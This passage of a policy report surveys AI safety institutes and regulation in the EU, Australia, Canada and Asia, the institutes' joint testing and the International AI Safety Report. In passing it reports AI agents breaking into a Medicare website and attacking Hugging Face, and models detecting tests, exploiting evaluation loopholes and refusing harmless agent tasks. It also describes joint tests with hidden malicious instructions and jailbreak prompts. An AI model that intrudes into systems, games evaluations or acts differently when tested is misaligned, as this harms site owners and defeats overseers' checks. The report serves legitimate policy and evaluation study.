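According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The UK institute's technical team is roughly three times as large and does not have to enforce rules on companies. Because governments have to compete with AI companies for the same experts, the Commission plans to draw on the scientific panel and on specialist AI safety firms.

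The AI Office's experience also helps test the theory that companies are warier of a tester that can punish them. The UK institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The delay fits the theory, but it may have other causes. The Commission could not demand access before August, and the UK institute already had years of experience and an agreement with Anthropic. ENISA got access soon after the Commission's powers took effect, which suggests that legal powers can help testers get access as well as hinder them, although ENISA does not enforce the rules and the companies may have provided the models voluntarily.

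Some critics think the AI Office has been too passive. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post (reported by 高, 2026, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai). In November several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' statements about their computing power and test results, since the strictest duties depend largely on what companies themselves declare.

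Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT warned in August against spending all the AI Office's resources on hacking and loss of control while neglecting fundamental rights. The known questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn were mostly about containment, which gives her warning some support, though the panel has also started work on manipulation and wider social risks. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, feared that the Trump administration would treat enforcement as an attack on American business. A fine or a recall would test that fear much more than a request for documents does.

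## Australia and Canada: advice on binding rules that was not adopted

The EU passed its AI Act before it asked experts to work out the details. In Australia and Canada, experts and legislators spent years designing binding rules that the governments then dropped. Both countries also set up safety institutes, and some critics saw Australia's institute as a replacement for the binding rules. Australia changed course in November 2026 by announcing a regulator for frontier AI companies, but its plan differs a good deal from what the experts had helped to design.

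### Ten guardrails

Australia's science minister, Ed Husic, appointed a temporary AI Expert Group in early 2024. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024), the group was to advise on transparency, testing and accountability, including options for "guardrails" in high-risk settings. Husic did not ask it whether to regulate, because the government had just concluded from a public consultation that voluntary commitments by companies would not prevent harm. The twelve members first met on 2 February, and their term ran until 30 June. Most were academics in computing or law, such as the AI researcher Toby Walsh, and none worked for a large AI company.

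That September the department published its proposals. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) contains ten guardrails. An organisation that developed or used high-risk AI would have to:

1. Publish who is accountable for the system and how the organisation will comply with the rules.
2. Identify and reduce risks.
3. Secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data.
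4. Test the model before release and monitor it afterwards.
5. Make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene.
6. Tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates content.
7. Let people challenge outcomes that affect them.
8. Share information about risks with other companies in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance.
10. Carry out assessments to certify compliance.

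Whether a use was high-risk would depend on its possible effects on people's rights, health, safety and legal position, and on how severe and widespread those effects could be. An automated CV scanner that decides whether an applicant is suitable would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not. The department also proposed to cover all general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Developers would have to test these models for dangerous capabilities by attacking them.

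The paper left open how to make the guardrails binding. Parliament could amend existing laws field by field, pass a framework law and adjust the others to fit it, or pass one AI act for the whole economy. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) report in *Taking responsibility* that the consultation ran for a month and that the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October.

The expert group had some influence on the proposals, since the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that it had developed the guardrails in consultation with the group. But the department had also studied foreign laws, and it adapted its definition of a general-purpose model from Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Its rule that companies should make their "best efforts" to label AI-generated content also resembled a Canadian proposal.

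A Senate select committee was studying AI at the same time, and in November 2024 it recommended the strongest of the three options. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) lists thirteen recommendations, starting with a dedicated law on high-risk uses across the economy. The senators wanted the law to name general-purpose models as high-risk. They also asked for protections at work, payment for artists and writers whose work developers use, and a legal framework for automated decisions in government services.

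### How Australia dropped the guardrails

Husic left office in May 2025. Three months later the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic and social policy, published an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). In draft recommendations reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2025), the commission supported AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, where the government could neither adapt existing rules nor write rules that apply to any technology. It advised ministers to pause work on the guardrails until they had finished reviewing gaps in existing law.

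Some respondents accepted the principle but opposed the pause. In its comments on *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, agreed that AI-specific law should be a last resort and preferred not to have a comprehensive AI act. It still wanted work on the guardrails to continue because the technology was changing quickly. The Gradient Institute (2025), a research organisation whose chief executive had sat on the expert group, objected that the commission was assuming it was safe to wait. It also questioned whether existing regulators and courts had the technical knowledge to assess the risks. The disagreement was largely about whether AI would cause serious harm before the reviews could finish.

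The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), states that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal". Kimberlee Weatherall had been a member of the expert group.

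The commission's advice matched the decision, but its influence is uncertain. Its final report came out on 19 December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies*, so only the August draft could have affected the plan. The change of minister may have mattered more. IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* describes Husic as the driving force behind the guardrails, links their end to his departure, and criticises the government for abandoning them "with almost no explanation". Without an official explanation, it is hard to tell whether the commission persuaded ministers or gave them a justification for a decision they already wanted to make.

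Developments abroad had also weakened the case for the guardrails. The department had argued in 2024 that Australia should keep in step with other countries, citing the Canadian bill and Labour's plans for one in Britain. By December 2025 the Canadian bill had failed and British ministers had repeatedly postponed theirs. Australia was also competing for investment. The government boasted in April 2026 that the country had ranked second in the world for capital investment in data centres in 2024, with US$6.7 billion.

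That figure comes from the Australian Government's (2026) reply to the Senate committee, which took about 16 months to arrive. By then, ministers had rejected the committee's main recommendation. They had also dropped a permanent advisory body funded in the 2024 budget, according to Startup Daily. The body would have given outside experts a continuing role after the temporary group dissolved.

### What the Australian institute does

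The plan included an A$29.9 million AI Safety Institute instead of the guardrails, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. The government's reply to the Senate gives the funding as A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, a small fraction of the British institute's budget.

The Australian institute tests frontier models and studies both the dangers that arise from how developers build a model and the harm to people when someone uses it. It advises ministers and helps existing regulators make sure that AI companies obey Australian law. The government said in its reply that the institute "will not be a regulator".

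The institute's known output is modest. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a ministerial release from July 2026, reports that the institute had started testing frontier systems and set up research partnerships with the national science agency, CSIRO. The institute had also finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of several AI agents acting together, and was working with its counterparts in other countries. The release does not name any model the institute tested or any decision that changed because of its work.

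### The Medicare breach

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that he would legislate after all. A new Office of AI in his department would draft national standards, and Parliament would receive a bill in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. But the standards mainly covered energy use in data centres and payment for creative workers. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, presented them in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* as a way to ensure AI investments were "on Australia's terms". Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a further list of priorities from 20 July, including privacy, consumer protection and a "digital duty of care".

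The government did not yet know that on 18 June an OpenAI agent had broken into a public website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not report the breach until September, and later apologised for it and for its slow response. Ministers commissioned a rapid review. On 10 November they accepted all 18 of its recommendations, and Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

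| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Standards announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers and users of high-risk AI; developers of all general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Testing | Organisations test their systems and certify compliance | Companies must allow independent evaluation |
| Incidents | Monitoring and record-keeping | Rapid reports to the government |
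| People affected by AI decisions | Right to know and to challenge the outcome | Not among the announced duties |
| Enforcement | Three legal options | New regulator with financial penalties |

The new standards are stricter for frontier developers than the old guardrails, but they offer nothing to job applicants rejected by a CV scanner. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that companies would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing how their safety frameworks work. The government had not yet decided how large the penalties would be.

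The breach explains this decision much better than the expert group's advice does. Albanese presented the regulator as a response to the breach, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and the duty to report incidents quickly directly addresses OpenAI's three-month delay. The review's advice probably played an important part, since it had recommended that ministers consider mandatory reporting. Officials may also have drawn on the 2024 proposals, but two years of consultation had not produced a law, and the government announced one about two months after it learned of the breach.

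Albanese exaggerated when he called Australia "the first mover in this space". The EU and California already had binding duties for frontier developers, and Australia had not yet passed its law.

### Canada's bill in committee

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It was part of Bill C-27, which also proposed changes to privacy law. The first version of AIDA applied to "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later, so MPs could not tell which systems they would be regulating.

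The House of Commons industry committee studied the bill. In November 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent it a long set of amendments. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes several of them in its guardrails paper:

- Developers of any general-purpose model would have to assess foreseeable harm, test whether their precautions worked, describe the system in plain language and allow for human oversight.
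- Organisations would need an accountability framework, with clear roles for staff and policies on data and risk.
- The law would list high-impact uses, in areas such as employment and access to services.

The witnesses disagreed about whether to save the bill. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified to the US Senate the previous summer, urged MPs to pass a law quickly even if it was imperfect. Other experts wanted to separate AIDA from the privacy reform or start again, because the government had consulted too few people before writing it. According to DLA Piper (2026), many in the technology industry thought AIDA might be stricter than the EU's Act, which they considered unworkable for a medium-sized country trying to attract AI companies.

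Champagne's amendments answered the criticism that the original bill was too vague. They are some evidence that critics influenced the text, though Bengio could not have prompted them because he testified afterwards. The committee had not sent the bill back to the House when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Prorogation ended the session and its unfinished bills, so AIDA never got a final vote. AIDA arguably had more effect in Australia, where officials borrowed from it, than in Canada.

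### Canada's institute, advisers and strategy

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. It conducts its research through CIFAR, a research organisation that funds independent scientists, and the National Research Council, a government agency. Like its Australian counterpart, it cannot regulate companies. The government also took advice from a standing council on AI and from a smaller group on AI safety led by Bengio.

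After the 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. That autumn Solomon gave a task force about a month to collect ideas for a national strategy. Safety was only one of its subjects, alongside research, business adoption and computing infrastructure.

The strategy, *AI for All*, followed on 4 June 2026. The Government of Canada promises in *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) to make security and safety "paramount". In his introduction to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Solomon says he also wants small businesses to adopt AI widely and compete abroad. The government promised laws on privacy and online safety but nothing like AIDA. Narcity's *Federal government’s new AI strategy will emphasize trust, minister says* reports that Solomon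 would lead on the privacy bill and the culture minister, Marc Miller, on online harms. Lawyers interviewed for Mach's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (2026) expected safeguards to come through several laws instead of one.

The task force probably did not cause the decision to do without an AI law. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, writes in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that Solomon began the process by saying that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. The minister therefore held this view before his advisers reported. Geist also thought the strategy included generous funding but left many of the hard choices for later.

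### Did the institutes replace the laws?

If a government used an institute as a substitute for legislation, it would probably create the institute around the time it abandoned the law, and cite it when asked why there was no law. If the government's priorities had simply changed, a new minister or a new economic policy would probably come first, and the institute would play little part in the argument about the law.

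Australia fits the first description fairly well. The government presented the institute in the same plan that dropped the guardrails, and introduced its funding with the words "To support this approach". Startup Daily interpreted the institute as a move towards expertise inside government and away from regular outside oversight. But the government's priorities had also changed by then, as Husic had gone, the Productivity Commission had recommended a pause, and ministers were courting investors. Most likely, these changes led the government to drop the guardrails, and the institute made that decision easier to defend. That would be symbolic use, although the institute also does real work.

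The institute could not have replaced most of the guardrails in practice. It can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but it cannot require employers to tell job applicants that software is used to assess them, or to give them a way to appeal.

In Canada, the evidence suggests that the government dropped AIDA because its priorities changed, not because the institute had replaced the bill. The institute opened while AIDA was still before Parliament, and the same government supported both, so it evidently did not intend one to replace the other. The bill died when the session ended. Carney's government then chose not to revive it and said it would pursue privacy and online safety laws instead. The institute may have made that choice easier, but Solomon's criticism of earlier regulatory plans is enough to explain it.

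Timing may also partly explain why the two countries later took different paths. Canada published its strategy two weeks before the Medicare breach and about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In April 2026, Australia's government already had its own institute and was as content with existing laws as Canada's. It turned to binding rules for frontier developers only after an AI agent broke into one of its websites.

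## Institutes in Asia and the international network

The international network consists of ten institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea included its institute in a binding law, Japan relies mostly on guidance, and Singapore organised much of the network's joint testing. India and China have similar bodies outside the network.

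### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the act calls on the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute that researches and analyses safety risks. Article 12, in the text published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), is devoted to the institute.

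The South Korean institute is therefore established in law, unlike its British and American counterparts, which makes it harder for a new minister to abolish or redirect it. But the law gives the main powers over companies to the government. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists fines for companies that refuse government inspections or disobey corrective orders. The ministry has promised a one-year grace period before it imposes any.

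*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, recommends amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use and publish its findings. It also recommends dropping the amount of computing used in training as a criterion for regulation, on the grounds that it predicts risk poorly.

The safety duties are in Article 32, and the ministry issued guidelines on them on 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026), companies must determine whether the duties apply to them, identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout a system's life, and monitor it continuously. Officials called the legal safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That claim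 is hard to defend, since the EU's AI Act came first.

The institute did not shape the duties the law gave it. It was about a month old when the law passed, and the OECD's database entry on the *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the Assembly had merged 19 bills after more than four years of discussion. The institute had a better chance of influencing the guidelines, because it was 14 months old by then and was the obvious source of technical advice. But the ministry, not the institute, issued them, and the law had already settled what companies had to do.

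Some of the institute's output helps Koreans follow rules and debates from elsewhere. In July 2026 it published a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice (Korea AISI, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간*, 2026), which Korean companies that sell models in Europe can use to learn what the AI Office expects. The institute also publishes a regular forecast based on which terms are most central in news coverage of AI safety. In the fourth issue, "governance" ranked first on all three measures of centrality, Korea AISI reported in May 2026. News coverage is weak evidence of which dangers will grow.

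### Japan, Singapore and France

Japan's institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, has concentrated on telling companies how to test their own systems. In September 2024 it published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red-teaming. The institute's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), groups its main activities under evaluation methods, standards and conformity assessment, international cooperation, and wider use in industry.

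The AI law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 suits this approach. It promotes AI research and use, sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and calls for companies to cooperate with government policy, but imposes no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. A Japanese company can therefore ignore the institute's guides without breaking the law, whereas a Korean company will face fines for disobeying a corrective order once the grace period ends. Yet the Japanese institute may have more say over the content of safety policy, because it writes the guidance itself, while the Korean institute works under duties that legislators chose.

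Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that already had a government grant. By autumn 2024 Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Its best-known tool is Moonshot, free software for testing language models, which the network used in all three of its joint tests.

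France's member is INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that the government formed in early 2025 from existing state bodies, including its cybersecurity agency. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA has advised evaluators with little money to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. It also advised them to start with light tests and go deeper only where they find a signal.

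### India and China

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of a national AI programme. The institute spreads research among universities and other partners instead of running a central laboratory, and the programme has funded work such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. India has not joined the network, although members planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

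China has a similarly decentralised arrangement. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris summit in February 2025, brings together existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its members do the technical work, and the Shanghai laboratory, for example, published a framework for managing frontier risks with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The association gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but it is not a single government testing body like the UK institute.

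China attended the Bletchley summit but was "notable by its absence" from the network's founding members, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*. Its absence limits any common testing method the network agrees on, because Chinese companies develop many of the most capable models that anyone can download.

### From San Francisco to San Diego

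The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. They planned to work on research, testing, guidance (including shared approaches to interpreting tests) and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

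The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch, governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content. South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years through its institute's programme. The United States was to provide $3.8 million through its aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year.

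After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This dropped "safety" from the name, following the British and American institutes' name changes that year. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

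### One model, three scores

The network's joint tests were meant more to improve testing methods than to judge particular models. In the pilot, run in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public question sets and got different results.

| Question set | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
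| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from a technical error, which the teams found by sharing their code and reading the model's answers together. Their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if the program cuts off its reasoning or misses its answer. Once the teams had fixed this, the three scores were within two percentage points of one another.

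The gap in reading comprehension scores came from defensible choices about how to prompt the model. The British team gave it basic instructions and no worked examples, and the Singaporeans added four examples. The Americans gave no examples, but they had the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions. Their F1 score was over nine points higher than the British team's. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P falls when an answer contains wrong material and recall R falls when it leaves out correct material.

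*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, concluded that the right amount of such effort depends on the purpose of the test. The British result may be closer to an ordinary user's experience, while the American result is a better guide to what a determined user could get out of the model. If a regulator set a limit of 80, whether the model exceeded it would depend on who ran the test.

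### Ten languages

The members ran a broader test, led by Singapore, for the Paris summit in February 2025. It covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

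*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the two models tested, one gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, especially against jailbreaks. Privacy was a surprising exception, with weaker safeguards in English.

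The automatic grader was less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the grader passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair and did not mention consent. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader passed the answer, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

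The institutes also applied lessons from the pilot to a parallel test of hacking ability, led by the United Kingdom. They agreed on the prompts in advance and all used the British software Inspect. This saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

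### Agents, and faults in the test itself

The third joint test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. In others, a careless agent could leak sensitive information, for example by posting a list of messages that included a password.

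*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, much lower than in the earlier test of conversations. Agents failed if they behaved dangerously, but also if they refused a harmless task or could not operate their tools. In English, such technical failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. The two grading models disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient.

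The United Kingdom led the hacking part, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The testers changed one setting at a time to find out which ones affected the score:

- The choice of question set mattered most. One model solved about two-thirds of the tasks in a set called Intercode, but only about a tenth of those in the harder Cybench.
- Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected one model and not the other. The first model's Intercode score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings.
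- Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Agents that lost a tool usually found a way round the gap, at the cost of much more computing.
- Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process made almost no difference, because the model that kept reaching the limit was mostly repeating itself.

The last finding may not hold for newer models, because the UK institute reported in 2026 that larger computing budgets did change what agents could do.

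Faults in the test environment also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really called "encrypt.py", a mistake that the final score alone would not have revealed.

### Who ran the tests

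Some members took part in joint tests without running them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the role of every member in the three exercises. They separated authority over design, such as choosing tasks and scoring rules, from control over infrastructure, such as computing power and access to models. The institutes that led each exercise had both. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three.

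Kenya's role grew from annotating Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Lack of money cannot fully explain Kenya's limited role, because Canada is a rich country in much the same position. The published documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

This division of work may have made the results less accurate. The automatic graders in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institution belonged to the network, and Kenya did not control the grading tools. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice the errors had little power to change the tools.

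### Where the shared methods went

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the third. The network turned instead to written guidance, publishing eight points of agreement in February 2026, which UK AISI described in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should set clear objectives, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain their results are. They had not settled how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

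The network published its first full guidance document in July, when members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. It advises them to check automatic grades against human judgments and to score all models by the same rules, lessons that members had learned through difficulties in their joint tests. The document leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how models tend to behave, which are among the most important methods for judging frontier models. Members have said they will work on agents next.

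The network has mostly taken its methods from strong national institutes. The guidance builds on a NIST document and recommends software from Britain and Singapore. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the February consensus reflected many of its own institute's efforts. The Americans influenced even the exercise they missed, because the hacking tests used the US institute's version of Cybench.

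There is less evidence of influence in the other direction. The guidance notes that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but the experts finished the code a year before the guidance appeared, and those standards are common across science. The network more plausibly helped the AI Office build its skills. The office's staff formed one of three teams that ran the hacking tests in 2025, a year before the office could enforce the AI Act.

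The clearest effect on national practice is a joint study by Singapore and South Korea. In the agent test, members had noticed that agents had difficulty handling sensitive data even in harmless tasks. The two institutes then designed 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, to study the problem further, as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains. This is instrumental use of the network's work, but it changed only what the two institutes chose to study next. The joint tests used models that were already public, so they could not have influenced those models' release.

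### A narrower purpose

At the launch, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned against advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences, TIME reported. The founding statement included a promise to benefit all of humanity, but fifteen months after the launch, NIST said that the US institute took part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for American interests.

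The new name changed the daily work less than this contrast suggests. The pilot was already about methods and was explicitly not meant to produce new findings on safety. A technical agenda may also have kept the Americans involved, since better measurement is useful even to governments that disagree about what to do with the results. The Americans missed the agent test in 2025 but hosted the San Diego meeting that December, and the Trump administration probably would not have stayed in a body devoted to "safety".

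But the members have also narrowed their ambitions. In 2024 they planned to find shared ways of interpreting tests, but the 2026 guidance excludes interpretation. Two institutes can now follow the same procedure and get the same score without agreeing on whether the model is too dangerous to release. Membership also did not protect cooperation between the network's two most important members. In September 2026, while the UK institute was coordinating the network, the White House's request interrupted the institute's access to new American models.

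## The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panels

The network of institutes lets its members decide what test results mean. Two international groups of scientists try to interpret the evidence for governments as a whole. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the first group, which writes the International AI Safety Report. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly created the second, a scientific panel, in 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Both groups describe evidence and leave policy to governments.

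### How the report is made

More than 30 people write the report. The figure of 100 experts that usually accompanies it also includes advisers and reviewers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the process. Specialists comment on early drafts of each part, and the writers then send a combined draft to three groups:

- an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate
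- senior advisers, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton
- companies and civil society organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

The writers use the comments "where appropriate", and Bengio has final responsibility. Governments can therefore object to a sentence before publication but cannot remove it. The companies can correct mistakes about their own products, but they also have an interest in a milder text.

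Britain plays a larger role in the report than other countries. Nine staff of the UK institute work in its secretariat, alongside five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, and the British state owns the copyright. If a future British government lost interest, the report would need a new host organization.

The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for countries as different as China, India and the United Kingdom to take part, because a government can accept a finding about hacking without agreeing to a law. But a minister could easily read some findings as advice, such as the conclusion that several layers of safeguards manage risk better than one.

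| Date | Publication | Content |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | First summary of the evidence, before the Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | First full report | Wide range of risks, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
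| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | Only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems; forecasts and scenarios |

In a foreword to the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the British government called AI safety "a shared global issue" and hoped that the report would help with difficult policy choices. The two updates were not originally planned. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could no longer keep up with the technology. No further edition or update appears to have followed by early December 2026.

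### What the writers concluded

The 2026 edition divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread use. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The writers did not know how far the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds people back.
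- **Cyberattacks.** Criminals and groups linked to states already use AI. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software.
- **Manipulation.** In experiments, text written by AI can change people's beliefs as effectively as text written by people. Real cases exist but were not yet widespread.
- **Loss of control.** The writers judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.
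- **Work.** Early studies showed no effect on total employment, but some decline in demand for people starting out in exposed occupations such as writing.

Experts disagreed most about the future. Economists were divided over whether new jobs would replace those that AI takes over. The International AI Safety Report reached no conclusion on whether hackers or defenders would gain more from AI. For AI progress up to 2030, it used four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to faster improvement than today. The deepest dispute is over whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Bengio and Hinton have warned that it could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed such fears as nonsense. A review of existing research cannot settle this dispute because much of it concerns systems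 that nobody has built.

In its second full edition, published in February 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year, a change from the first edition that directly affects the safety institutes. Models were more often telling tests apart from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Bengio said that researchers had read models' written reasoning and found that the difference in behaviour between tests and real use was "not a coincidence". The UK institute later found that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs, which supports the report's conclusion.

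Governments kept relying on such tests. In May 2026 the American institute signed voluntary testing agreements with three more developers, and in December British ministers were arguing about whether to make testing compulsory. This may not be a mistake, because a test can show that a model is dangerous even if it cannot show that the model is safe. But the finding is a reason not to treat a good result as sufficient evidence of safety, and a further reason to monitor models after release.

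### Citation and effect

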